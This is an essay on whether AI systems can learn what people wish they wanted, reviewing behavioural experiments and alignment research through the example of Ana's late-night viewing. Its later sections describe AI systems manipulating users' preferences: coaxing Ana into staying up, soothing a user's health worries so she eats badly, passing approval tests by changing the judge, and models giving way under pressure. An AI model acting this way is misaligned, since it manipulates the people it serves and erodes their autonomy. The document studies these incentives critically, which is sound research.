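An AI that gave the adopted rule lexical priority would have changed the choices in all 468 cases, but the participants changed them in fewer than half. When they resolved the conflict, they usually sided with the rule, as we would expect if they had a second-order preference with some but not unlimited weight.

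Adopting a rule looks like a preference about which of one's later preferences to act on, but a participant may simply have expected her own choices to agree with the rule, and let it choose to save effort. The opposite rules don't exclude this explanation, because she would expect her own choices to conflict with them. Under the axiom of stochastic dominance, one takes the lottery that gives the better chance of beating any given prize. Ninety percent of participants adopted this axiom, but anyone who likes money has a reason to, just as Ben had a reason to want to prefer mud.

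The later stage is better evidence, because a participant who sees that her choice broke the rule and changes it to follow the rule is giving up a choice she made. But we don't know whether she still preferred the lottery she gave up, like Jeffrey's smoker putting out his cigarette, or was only correcting a mistake, such as a misread percentage. One participant said that the choices that broke the rule had troubled them most, and that they changed all of those choices to follow it. That suggests a third possibility, that people follow a rule when they have hardly any preference of their own.

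The people most like Ana may be those who kept both the rule and the choices that broke it. They may have sincerely wanted both to be consistent and to have the lotteries they had picked, or they may have been tired. Participants left 31 percent of conflicts in place at their first opportunity to revise choices under a given axiom, and 40 percent at their last. In a version that charged them $1 for making their own choice instead of using the rule, that share rose from 33 to 65 percent.

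### What the replications found

Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter online experiment with 500 people that tested only one axiom, independence. Under this axiom, if you prefer one lottery to another, you should still prefer it when both are mixed with the same third lottery. This time, participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31 percent of violations, and to fit its opposite in 31 percent as well.

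Some participants who sided with the axiom may have been deferring to it. Those with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses questions with tempting wrong answers, changed their choices about twice as often as they gave up the axiom. Those with above-average scores did each about equally often. We therefore can't assume that people reveal their more reflective preference whenever they side with a principle, though the scores don't establish who was right.

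Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time, accounting for the many choices each participant made and the unequal number of questions per axiom. People adopted every axiom more often than its opposite, but they were reliably more willing to correct their choices for only two of the six, transitivity and Morgenbesser's rule.

Bayle and colleagues then repeated the experiment online for Morgenbesser's rule, with 451 Americans and a preregistered analysis plan. Participants who had adopted the rule and broken it changed their choices to fit it in 21 percent of those cases on average, compared with 7 percent for the opposite rule. The original effect appeared again, but it was smaller than in the laboratory, where the corresponding figures were 71 and 17 percent.

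The replication also gives reason to doubt that an AI can rely on stated meta-preferences. In it, 78 percent of participants adopted Morgenbesser's rule and 51 percent adopted its opposite, so at least 29 percent adopted both, even though the two rules always lead to opposite choices. If an AI had offered these people only Morgenbesser's rule, the sensible one, it would have recorded a meta-preference for consistency in all of them.

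For the other axioms, Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise a violation even when somebody points it out, because most of these axioms involve lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries. They also suggest that people who break the independence axiom may reject it as a principle. An AI would need to know which explanation applies to a person, since she may still want to follow an axiom if she doesn't recognise that she has broken it, but not if she rejects it.

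*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments that have tried to distinguish mistaken violations of axioms from intended ones. In 2024, Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse used a different method. They gave people Savage's argument for the independence axiom directly and found that violations persisted. All these experiments concern the form of a person's preferences. Someone can want her choices to be consistent without minding whether they are cautious or bold, whereas Ana wants a particular preference to prevail.

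### Showing people that their answers conflict

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, describing the same investments in different ways. One version might describe two successive 50 percent chances, and another a single 25 percent chance. The students then saw pairs of their own answers and said whether it made sense for the two to differ. They could change either answer, both or neither. The experiment had no step in which students adopted a rule.

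To measure how much the invitation itself made students change their minds, the researchers also showed them pairs of answers that already agreed. Of the 275 students invited back two to four weeks later, 237 came. They revised 46 percent of their conflicting pairs to make them agree, but changed only 1.9 percent of the pairs that already agreed. Over the two sessions, such conflicts fell from 22.4 to 8.4 percent of those possible.

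Students broke one principle about as often at the end (14.2 percent of the time) as at the start (13.9 percent). Under this principle, a choice between two investments shouldn't depend on whether you have already turned down a safer one. The procedure doesn't seem to have pushed students towards every principle equally, which is some reassurance that they weren't merely trying to please the experimenters.

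A student can change an answer without having a second-order preference. She may have noticed an arithmetic error and simply want the better pension. When Benjamin and colleagues asked students why they had revised an answer, 45.7 percent of the replies were that they had made a mistake at first, but 38.4 percent were that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted.

Benjamin and colleagues take the second reply to mean that deliberation helped students understand their preferences better. It could equally mean that the questions created a new preference, as Savage's reflection on his lottery tickets may have done.

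The second session suggests that many of the new answers did not last. On average, students began the first session with 1.1 circular sets of preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and ended it with 0.1. When they came back, they had 0.8. They had learned something, since they started with fewer than before, but they had to repeat most of the corrections.

Their choices were a little steadier than that. Among students who faced the same sums of money in both sessions, 72.5 percent of initial choices and 77.7 percent of final choices matched across the two sessions. Reconsidering therefore made their preferences slightly more stable. Even so, more than a fifth of their reconsidered choices differed a few weeks later. These were also first-order choices about money, which most people have thought about more than which desires they would like to have.

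People's opinions about principles can also be a poor guide to their behaviour. The researchers described a game-show winner who prefers the first of three piles of prizes to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. In the first session, 54.4 percent of the returning students said they could imagine feeling this way, but their answers had almost no correlation with how often their own preferences were circular. In an older experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, which Benjamin and colleagues describe, most participants obeyed the independence axiom in one problem but rated the argument against it as more convincing.

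### Wanting to use a phone less, or to stop smoking

Studies of phone use and smoking are closer to Ana's problem, which isn't about consistency between lotteries, but they provide weaker evidence that anyone has a preference about a preference.

The largest experiment of this kind is the one on phone limits, mentioned earlier with Brown's comparison of phone users to the unwilling addict. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) combined the limits with payments for using social media less. According to a later policy brief, The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026), the experiment had 1,933 participants and ran in three-week periods. In the third period, some participants received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use.

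People who had received the bonus kept using social media less after it ended. This is relevant to the question Bruckner's view left open, whether Ana could come to like early nights by reluctantly having a few. Using a phone less for three weeks does seem to make it less tempting for a while. But the records only measure time spent on the apps, and people can still miss a habit after they have lost it.

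Allcott and colleagues used a model of habit and self-control to estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. They treat the amount people would choose for themselves in advance as the standard, and any use beyond it as the problem. This is a reasonable way to measure self-control, but it compares first-order preferences at different times and leaves out what people think of those preferences.

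Allcott and colleagues also found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems. If Ana expects to stop after one video but usually watches four, she may have little reason to wish for a different desire, because she doesn't realise how strong her current one is. An AI could tell her how many she watches. The wish she then formed would be better informed, but the AI would have partly caused it.

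Smokers seem to offer far more evidence. In *Adult Smoking Cessation* (2024), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022, 67.7 percent wanted to quit. It also reported that 53.3 percent had tried to in the past year and only 8.8 percent had recently succeeded. In a survey by Geoffrey Fong and colleagues (2004), about 90 percent of smokers in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia agreed that they wouldn't start smoking if they had their time again.

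Wanting to quit is the respectable answer, so some smokers may give it insincerely and the first figure may be too high. The attempts are stronger evidence, since quitting is unpleasant even for a week, though they are also self-reported. But a smoker can want to quit without wanting to be rid of the craving. If she wants to live to see her grandchildren, she has a first-order preference for health, and she may be fond of the craving. Even regret at having started can be about money and coughing. Many smokers surely do hate the craving itself, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict does, but we can't learn how many from these questions.

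### Paying to be bound

People who will pay to restrict themselves are at least not just saying what sounds good. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose only benefit was to give them a reason not to smoke. Smokers who signed up deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. They got their money back if they passed, and otherwise it went to charity.

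Eleven percent of the smokers who were offered the account signed up. Smokers who were offered it were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't, and the difference persisted in surprise tests at twelve months. If the offer affected only the people who signed up, about one in four of them quit smoking because of the account.

These smokers clearly meant what they said, but people can bind themselves without having a second-order preference. Odysseus could have himself tied to the mast simply because he preferred not to be wrecked and expected his preference to change once the Sirens began to sing. Similarly, a smoker who knows she will want a cigarette on Friday can bind herself to protect her lungs. She may also wish she didn't want the cigarette, but that makes no difference to the contract, which penalises smoking, not the desire to smoke.

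Demand for commitment contracts doesn't establish that people have a self-control problem. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered 1,248 gym members contracts that penalised them for going too seldom. Many accepted, and the contracts did get people to exercise more. But about half of those who accepted also took up a contract that penalised them for going too often.

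It is hard to think of a second-order preference that would explain both. Some people may not have understood the offer, or may have felt that signing up for something was sensible. Carrera and colleagues found little connection between taking up a contract and having self-control problems, and demand for the contracts fell when they told people more about how such problems work. The gym members resemble the participants in Bayle and colleagues' replication who adopted both a rule and its opposite. In both cases, researchers discovered the error only because they had offered something that almost nobody should want.

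The Philippine result still holds despite this, because the urine tests measured whether people had stopped smoking, regardless of why they signed. But this does mean that an AI shouldn't treat a lock on Ana's phone as proof of what she wants most deeply. Before relying on the lock, the AI could find out whether she would also have accepted one that kept the videos playing.

### Asking people what they want to see

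Social media companies could use people's stated wishes without asking them to sign a contract. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's ranking with a list of the latest tweets from the accounts a user followed. They collected tweets from 806 users' feeds in February 2023 and asked the users about them, including whether they wanted to see such tweets.

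The platform's algorithm, which favoured tweets that users were likely to respond to, showed them more emotional and hostile political content than the plain list did. Of the political tweets the algorithm picked, 62 percent expressed anger, compared with 52 percent of those in the plain list. Users said the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they didn't prefer these tweets to the ones in the plain list.

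Milli and colleagues then worked out what would happen if a feed ranked tweets by what users said they wanted. Angry, partisan and hostile tweets became less common, but the new ranking might also reinforce users' existing views, because people are more inclined to want tweets from their own side. A feed could therefore follow users' stated wishes and leave them knowing less about what their opponents think, which some users might also regret.

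The gap between what people respond to and what they say they want is evidence against taking clicks at face value, but it doesn't show a conflict between first- and second-order preferences. A user who says she doesn't want to see an angry tweet is stating a first-order preference about tweets. She may have replied to it because it made her furious, without wanting to read more like it. Ana is different because she does want the next video.

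### Measuring the wish itself

Nobody seems to have published a large survey in which people state which preferences they would like to have, then answer the same question again weeks or months later. Many existing studies could have come much closer to this by adding one question.

| Evidence | Does it require a second-order preference? | A question that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting an axiom (Nielsen and Rehbeck) | No, if people expect to follow it anyway | Should the rule still choose for you if you turn out to prefer the other lottery? |
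| Changing a choice to fit the axiom (Nielsen and Rehbeck; Bayle and colleagues) | Only if the original choice still appeals | Which lottery would you take if you had no rule? |
| Revising conflicting answers (Benjamin and colleagues) | No | Did you misread the options, or do you want to want something else? |
| Setting limits on a phone (Allcott and colleagues) | No | If the day had more hours in it, would you still want your phone to tempt you less? |
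| Wanting to quit smoking, or paying to be bound | No | If cigarettes were harmless and free, would you want to lose the craving? |
| Saying which tweets one wants to see (Milli and colleagues) | No | Do you wish that tweets like this interested you less? |

These questions also have weaknesses. Few people can say confidently how they would feel about harmless cigarettes. The question about tweets encourages virtuous answers, since hardly anyone likes to admit to being content with enjoying quarrels. Researchers could use the method that worked for axioms and gym contracts by asking some participants whether they wish such tweets interested them *more*. If many people said yes to each version, the answers would reflect the wording rather than a second-order preference.

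How stable a person's answers need to be depends on how the AI uses them. Under the weighted rule with Ana's earlier numbers, the AI chose sleep whenever the strength of her meta-preference was above 0.2. Suppose the real strength is 0.25, but her daily answers are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. About 31 percent of them will fall below 0.2, and on those days the AI will play the next video. If the AI instead averages nine independent answers, their average will have a standard deviation of about 0.03 and fall below 0.2 only about 7 percent of the time.

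Averaging helps only with variation that cancels out. If Ana reports 0.4 at noon, when she makes the plan, and 0.1 at midnight, when she is holding the phone, the average of 0.25 doesn't describe her at either time. And if the AI always asks at breakfast after she has slept too little, nine answers will be no better than one, because they will all be skewed in the same way.

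## Whether an AI can learn second-order preferences without changing them

Most recommender systems never ask people what they wish they wanted. They record what people do and look for preferences that would explain it. If an AI could learn second-order preferences this way, it could learn Ana's wish without the risk of putting it into her head by asking. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that observing behavior isn't enough, however long the AI does it.

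### What behaviour leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. Her reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number for how much she wants it. Her planner, p, turns a reward function into behaviour, and includes all her skills, biases and weaknesses. Together they produce her policy, π, which is what she would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. An AI that observes π has to infer R from it.

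The trouble is that many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same policy. Write −R for the reward function that reverses every number in R, and −p for a planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its reverse. The two reversals cancel out:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A chess player who wants to win and plays well makes the same moves as one who wants to lose but is equally bad at losing. Watching more games wouldn't help the AI tell them apart, because the proof assumes the AI knows the player's policy perfectly, including what the player would do in positions that never come up. Any reward function fits any policy, since we can always pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and produces that policy.

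Suppose Ana's policy has only two entries. At midnight she plays the next video, and at noon she says "I wish I didn't". Each row of the table explains both actions.

| How she chooses | What she wants | Why she plays the video | Why she says "I wish I didn't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | Whatever she does | She wants to watch | She wants to say it |
| As badly as possible | The opposite of whatever she does | She wants to sleep | She wants to keep quiet |
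| Without regard to what she wants | Nothing | Habit | Habit |
| Sensibly at noon, but under a craving at midnight | To sleep, and to be rid of the craving | The craving wins | It's true |

We would dismiss the first three rows as silly, but Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations, doesn't justify this. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Since a pair determines the policy, this program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The programs for the silly pairs are hardly any longer than that. Given Ana's policy, we can get the first row by adding an instruction such as "score 1 for whatever Ana would do here and 0 for anything else". The program for the last row also has to specify when the craving comes, how strong it is and what else distorts her choices.

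They argue that a sensible account of a person will therefore be longer than the silly ones, but they don't prove this, partly because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible". Their argument about the reversed pairs is stronger. Turning any pair into its reverse takes only a short instruction, so simplicity can't distinguish someone who wants to sleep from someone who wants the opposite. The lengths depend on the programming language, and we could invent one in which the right account of Ana is very short, but we would have to know the right account first.

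### Whether "I wish I didn't" breaks the tie

To an AI that starts with no assumptions, Ana's remark is one more thing she does, and every row of the table already explains it, so it doesn't supply the evidence the AI was missing. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that we can simply rely on a person's own view of how rational she is, because people often can't see their own biases, and they judge their own values differently depending on things as trivial as the order of the questions.

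The remark becomes evidence if the AI assumes that Ana usually tells the truth about her desires when she is calm and has no reason to pretend. This is a normative assumption, since the AI can't learn it from her behaviour, but it is modest, and most of us make it about everyone we meet. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what others want and where they have gone wrong, which they couldn't do without sharing some assumptions of this kind.

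If the AI assumes Ana is being honest, it can conclude that she has a second-order preference, but not that watching the video is a mistake. She might honestly wish she wanted to sleep, and her midnight choice might still be the one that best represents her. On Arpaly and Schroeder's view, this could be so if the videos were a deep part of her life. To conclude that the choice is a mistake, the AI needs a second, far more controversial assumption about how much her wish counts.

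It might help to know how a person reaches her decisions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win. If she decided by working out the odds from her cards, she wants the money. If she ignored her cards and judged from Bob's confident manner that he had a better hand, she wants Bob. Likewise, we would learn something about Ana if we knew whether she thinks before reaching for the next video. But the parts of her brain aren't labelled, so working out her decision procedure would require further assumptions about what they represent.

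Language models have learned how people explain one another from a vast amount of writing, but this may not avoid the problem. If we described Ana's evenings to a model, it would probably say that she struggles with self-control. That is a reasonable reading, but it depends on the assumptions of the people who wrote the training text. The model might well say the same of her night-owl neighbour, who would disagree.

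### When more engagement means less benefit

Economists often assume that people have an impulsive system and a reflective one, and that the reflective system's judgement is the one that counts. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan built a model of media use on this assumption in "The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want" (2022). In their model, a platform aims only to benefit its users but can observe only their engagement, meaning how much they use it. A user continues whenever the next item tempts her impulsive system, and her reflective system decides whether to continue only when the item doesn't.

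A simplified version with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose the app has three videos each evening that Ana is glad to have seen. Each is worth 4 to her reflective system and any other video is worth 0, minus 1 per video for lost sleep. Once she has seen the good ones, her impulsive system leads her to start another with probability p after each video, so she watches p/(1 − p) more on average.

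| Good videos | p | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 9 | 11 |

Suppose Ana now watches seven videos a night. The platform could raise this to nine by finding two more good videos, which would increase her benefit from 5 to 11, or by making the worthless videos more tempting, which would reduce it to 3. A platform that only counts videos would record the same improvement either way. If it kept making the worthless videos more tempting, p would pass 0.9, the evening would do Ana more harm than good, and her reflective system would have a reason to delete the app. Kleinberg and his co-authors find the same pattern in their own model, where engagement can climb steadily until users suddenly quit.

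To tell the two improvements apart, the platform would need evidence from moments when Ana's reflective system guides her behavior. It could look at whether she reinstalls the app after a holiday, or ask her the next morning which videos she was glad to have seen. Deleting the app would also be evidence, but it would come only after she had lost a lot of sleep.

Even a platform with all this evidence would not have learned a second-order preference. In the model, Ana's reflective system chooses based on how much she values videos and sleep, and her impulsive system responds to temptation. She might have both systems and no opinion about which desires she would like to have.

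### Learning from conversation

A language model can ask someone what they want and why. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), GPT-3.5 questioned people about how an AI agent should behave, and a language model then used each conversation to judge new examples on that person's behalf.

In their first study, 21 people watched a blue figure gather apples and rubbish on a small orchard grid that it shared with three other figures, and judged whether it was behaving respectfully. The system showed each person a few contrasting scenes, inferred which features mattered to them and suggested others they might consider. It then prompted them to judge the scene for which its prediction was least certain. Finally, everyone labelled the same 50 scenes. People disagreed a good deal, and between them they used 12 features, such as whether the figure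 stayed in its own part of the orchard.

The system predicted a person's labels with an average accuracy of 68 percent, compared with 59 percent for a version without the reflective dialogue. This figure averages accuracy on respectful and disrespectful scenes, so random guessing would give 50 percent. In a second study, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid harming someone. The dialogue raised accuracy from 53 to 65 percent, but small neural networks trained on 30 of each person's labels reached 79 percent. Asking people to reflect seems to help most when they disagree with one another and the system has few examples to learn from.

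Some participants changed their minds during the dialogue, several because of features the system suggested. They labelled the scenes afterwards, so the system may have predicted their labels better partly because it had seen the conversation that changed their minds. Collecting labels before the dialogue as well would show how much of the gain came from learning people's views and how much from altering them. Blair and colleagues regard the changes as part of constructing a preference, which is fair if people had no settled definition of a respectful apple-picker. It would be more worrying if a conversation of about sixteen minutes also changed what Ana wants to want.

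These participants gave considered judgements about how a machine should behave. They didn't say which judgements they would like to have, so the study didn't measure second-order preferences.

### Giving way at midnight

An AI that has learned Ana's plan may still abandon it when she argues. Kelley and Riedl tested this in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), using 250 generated scenarios in which a user's strong immediate preference gets in the way of a long-term goal. For example, someone who wants to get fit without injury may insist on extreme workouts.

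One language model, Qwen3 235B, played both sides. For ten rounds, one copy defended the goal and the other objected. The defending copy had instructions either to keep its position or to reconsider it in light of the counterarguments. After each round, a different language model judged whether the defending copy still supported the goal.

The estimated odds that the defender would give way and side with the immediate preference rose by a factor of about 1.4 each round. Giving it a short description of the user's age, personality and circumstances made no reliable difference. But the odds were about 4.6 times as high when the objections drew on made-up personal experience as when they were generic.

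At midnight, Ana might get further by telling her assistant about her dreadful day than by repeating that she wants another episode. If she has spent the evening in a hospital waiting room, that is a good reason to relax the plan, and a sensible friend might agree. Kelley and Riedl's test counts any move away from the goal as drift, so it can't distinguish an assistant that caved in from one that learned something. Personal information can also make models less compliant. When people asked for advice in a single message, most of the nine models tested were more likely to challenge the user's framing of the problem if they had a description of the user.

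The scenarios set a long-term goal against a short-term preference, but both are first-order. For example, someone who wants to avoid injury may still be happy with her desire for extreme workouts. The users were also simulated, so the study shows how a language model responds to pressure, not what real people would have wanted it to do.

### Wanting to rely on AI less

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, September 2026) came closer to measuring a second-order preference by examining how often people ask language models to settle subjective personal questions for them. A user who asks "Am I being unreasonable?" is treating the model as an oracle, while one who asks "What perspectives might people have on this?" can still make up her own mind.

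Fifty-two people donated their chat histories, about 140,000 messages, and a language model sorted the messages into these kinds of request. Only 12 of the 52 had correctly identified their most common kind. After seeing a report on their own use, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, 4 said less than they would like and 25 said about the right amount. Nineteen said they intended to rely on it less as an oracle.

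Some of these people may have had a second-order preference. One felt "a little gross" about asking AI what to do more often than asking it for help working that out. But wanting to use AI less can also be a first-order preference, like wanting to spend less on taxis. To tell the difference, the researchers could have asked whether people wished they were less *inclined* to ask AI for decisions.

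The wording of the report may also have encouraged the answers. Cheng and colleagues took care not to suggest any harms, but they labelled the two kinds of request "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself". Few adults like to learn that they have been asking for someone to tell them what to think. They might have felt much better about the same messages if the first label had been "Give me a recommendation".

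In a separate experiment, 200 people compared pairs of replies to users' personal questions, and 198 remained after a check for bots. One reply in each pair came from an ordinary model, and the other from a version with extra training to leave more of the judgement to the user. One randomly assigned group said which reply they would prefer. The other group said which they would prefer if they wanted to reason for themselves and develop their own interpretation.

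The first group chose the less oracular reply 46 percent of the time, and the second chose it 53 percent of the time. So a model trained only on people's immediate choices would learn to give more oracular answers than one trained on choices people made while thinking about their own reasoning. But the difference is small, and 53 percent is barely distinguishable from an even split (p = 0.048). The statistical test also seems to treat every choice as independent, although each person made ten, so the evidence is weaker than a p-value of 0.048 would normally mean.

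The researchers gave the second group a goal and asked which reply suited it, so this experiment didn't measure the participants' own long-term goals, let alone their second-order preferences. The researchers might come closer to measuring those preferences by asking people which of the two goals they have when they bring a problem to a chatbot, and then which they would like to have.

### Which Ana keeps the score

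A chatbot's behaviour may affect how much people rely on it. Cheng and colleagues analysed conversations from an earlier three-week study, in which 1,015 Americans used a chatbot that flattered them, one that contradicted them or one that did neither. Requests for the chatbot to act as an oracle made up 5.4 percent of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5 percent to the contradicting one and 4.4 percent to the one that did neither. The share also rose over the three weeks with the flattering chatbot. The difference is small, about one message in a hundred, but the chatbots probably caused it, because users were assigned to them at random.

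Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a model of what an AI may do when its actions can change people's preferences. In the usual model, an action a_t changes the state of the world, s_t, and a fixed reward function scores the result. They add θ_t, the person's state of mind at time t, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action affects this too, and T gives the probabilities of what comes next:

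(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}) ~ T(· | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

The reward function, R_θ, now depends on the person's state of mind, θ. Ana's wish to prefer sleep could be part of θ, so it could change along with the rest of her state of mind. So before training the AI, we have to decide which of Ana's states of mind to use when scoring each night.

Suppose Ana starts the week wishing she preferred sleep. Every night, the AI can either help her to bed or coax her into staying up while telling her that she is a natural night owl. At first, she scores a night of help at 2 and a night of coaxing at −3. One night of coaxing turns her into a contented night owl, who scores coaxing at 4 and help at −1. If the AI does the same thing for seven nights, the totals depend on which set of scores is used.

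| Who scores each night | Formula | Help all week | Coax all week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana as she is that night | Σ R_{θ_t} | 14 | −3 + (6 × 4) = 21 |
| Ana as she was at the start | Σ R_{θ_0} | 14 | 7 × (−3) = −21 |
| Ana as she is at the end | Σ R_{θ_T} | 14 | 7 × 4 = 28 |

The first row resembles a recommender system that maximises clicks over many sessions, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time. The AI coaxes the user because six good nights outweigh one bad one. Carroll and colleagues show that, under weak conditions, this scoring method always rewards influencing the user if the AI plans far enough ahead.

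The second row resembles a way of training AI systems in which developers first learn what someone wants and then train the system to provide it. This protects the preferences Ana has now, but it would also protect her preferences if she had started the week as a contented night owl. Coaxing would then win by 28 to −7, and the AI would go on keeping her up even if she would otherwise have come to regret it. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a therapy chatbot learns that a man endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought, so it encourages them.

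Using the earlier preferences doesn't remove the incentive to change people, either. Another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. He hasn't pursued it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it. An AI that served only his original ambition would have a reason to push him into poetry and keep him there.

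### Passing a test by changing the judge

The third row of the table is an endorsement test, in which we let the AI act and then ask Ana whether she approves. Its appeal is that she judges the result for herself after experiencing it. She approves at the end of both weeks, but more strongly after the coaxing, so an AI trained to maximise her approval would learn to turn her into a night owl.

Carroll and colleagues describe an assistant that changes the second-order preferences of a woman called Alice. For the sake of her health, she asks it to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health works better than urging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and is sincerely satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request. The reflective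 endorsement condition in *Constructive Alignment* has the same weakness if we use it alone, because it judges the whole period by the person's preferences at the end.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI may change a person's wants even if it gives the new wants only a small probability of being the right standard, if those wants are very easy to satisfy. Suppose leaving Ana alone is worth 10. Persuading her to love whatever the app has most of would be worth 100 by her new wants and 9 by her old ones. If the AI gives the new wants a 5 percent chance of being the right standard, persuasion is worth (0.05 × 100) + (0.95 × 9) = 13.55, so it persuades her.

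An AI that was certain about Ana's original wants might instead take over her decisions. If it has correctly inferred that she wants to sleep but chooses badly at midnight, it can satisfy her wants better by choosing for her. Armstrong and Mindermann formally define an AI as overriding someone's wants when it puts her in a situation where she does badly by her own reward function. This doesn't solve the problem, because there is no natural baseline, so leaving her less than perfectly rational also counts as overriding her. They acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't yet capture self-determination.

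We could require Ana's approval before and after any change to her preferences. Coaxing would fail this test, because she objects to it at the start of the week. But many changes that people are glad of would fail too. Imagine Ana is frightened of water, and her first swimming lesson is worth −3 to her. After it she loves swimming, scores each lesson at 4 and would resent missing one. The numbers are the same as in the coaxing example, but most of us would be pleased for her. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their example of an AI that turns a man into a conspiracy theorist. The influence can look desirable if we keep the mathematics and change the story.

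The difference must therefore lie in something the scores leave out, such as how the change came about. Christman's historical test covers this, and applying it requires knowing what the AI said to Ana and whether she would have resisted if she had noticed what it was doing.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI whose actions can change preferences. They find that each either encourages some undesirable influence or is so restrictive that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change without any theory of how to do it. This is reasonable encouragement for an assistant that helps Ana occasionally, but it is less reassuring about a system that can try thousands of approaches on millions of people and keep whatever works.

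### Using only past data

One safeguard is to learn Ana's preferences from what she did before the AI could affect her, as Armstrong suggested in his early work on meta-preferences. The AI can't change last year's behaviour, so it has nothing to gain by trying. If she wrote in her diary last year that she wished she went to bed earlier, a newly released assistant can't have influenced that entry.

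The protection lasts only as long as the cut-off date stays fixed. If the company updates the record every month, any influence the AI has on her in January becomes part of the record in February. An AI that expects this has a reason to influence her now. If the company never updates the record, she may find at forty that her assistant is still acting on what she wanted at twenty-five.

Old records also reflect outside influence. The app that plays Ana's videos has spent years learning how to keep her watching, and it has affected her behaviour throughout her history. The original problem of inference also remains, because the AI still needs assumptions to tell her wants from her mistakes in a record of her behaviour.

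### Asking short questions

The AI could ask Ana directly but keep its questions short and ordinary, like the one-step hypotheticals in Armstrong's synthesis. A question like "Would you like late videos to tempt you less?" gives the AI little room to lead her through an argument. But the suggestions that changed people's definitions of respect were also short, so a short question may still change the person who answers it.

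Repeated questions can also create a wish that no single question could. If the AI asks Ana about her sleep every morning for a year, it may teach her to worry about sleep. She might now fully mean her wish, even though she might never have formed it if nobody had asked.

Researchers could at least measure this effect by asking a random half of a group about their second-order preferences every week, asking the other half only at the end, and comparing the answers. They could also vary the wording, so that some people hear about the dangers of late nights first and others hear about their pleasures first. An AI could use such questions with more confidence if the answers barely differed, but it would have reason to ask rarely and give the answers less weight if they differed a lot.

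### Removing the incentive to influence

We might instead try to build an AI that gains nothing by changing Ana, for example by making it plan only a short way ahead. If Ana scores each night by the preferences she has that night, the figures in the table give an AI that considers three nights 6 for helping her and 5 for coaxing her, so it helps. If it considers four nights, it gets 8 for helping and 9 for coaxing, so it coaxes. The safe limit depends on how quickly she changes and how much she likes the result, which the designer may not know. Carroll and colleagues also find that shortening the horizon can create incentives for other kinds of influence. For example, a system that plans only for tonight might use any trick that works tonight, even one that would lose Ana's trust by the weekend.

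Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt suggest a more targeted method in "Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" (2022). The designer marks something as off limits, in this case Ana's preferences, and trains the AI with no credit for benefits that come from changing them. The AI might still earn credit for finding her a good film, but not for making her easier to please.

This removes the AI's reason to influence Ana, but not the influence itself. An AI that chooses the most tempting video each night will strengthen her taste for tempting videos, whether or not it gains from that. The designer also needs a model of which benefits come about through her preferences, and has to decide how those preferences would have developed otherwise. If Ana would have spent the time on a different app that also influenced her preferences, it is hard to say what they would have been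 without influence.

### Asking how she may be changed

Franklin and colleagues' concept of preference-change preferences, meaning preferences about how one's own preferences change, addresses influence more directly. An AI that knew how Ana feels about running and about subliminal messages could suggest a running club and rule out the messages, even though both would leave her with the same preferences.

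Of these safeguards, only this one can use Ana's own standards to distinguish the swimming lessons from the coaxing. She might agree in advance to let an instructor help her through her fear, knowing that she will come to feel differently, but refuse to let an app talk her out of wanting to sleep. She is judging the method, so she doesn't need to predict whether she will be pleased afterwards.

But few people have detailed views about methods, and general views leave a lot to interpretation. Most of us would say an AI may persuade us but mustn't manipulate us. Suppose it tells Ana, truthfully, that she was short-tempered with her brother after each of her last five late nights. She might find this helpful, or she might think the AI was using her brother against her. To find out, the AI would have to ask her about particular methods, and its examples could influence what she comes to find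 acceptable.

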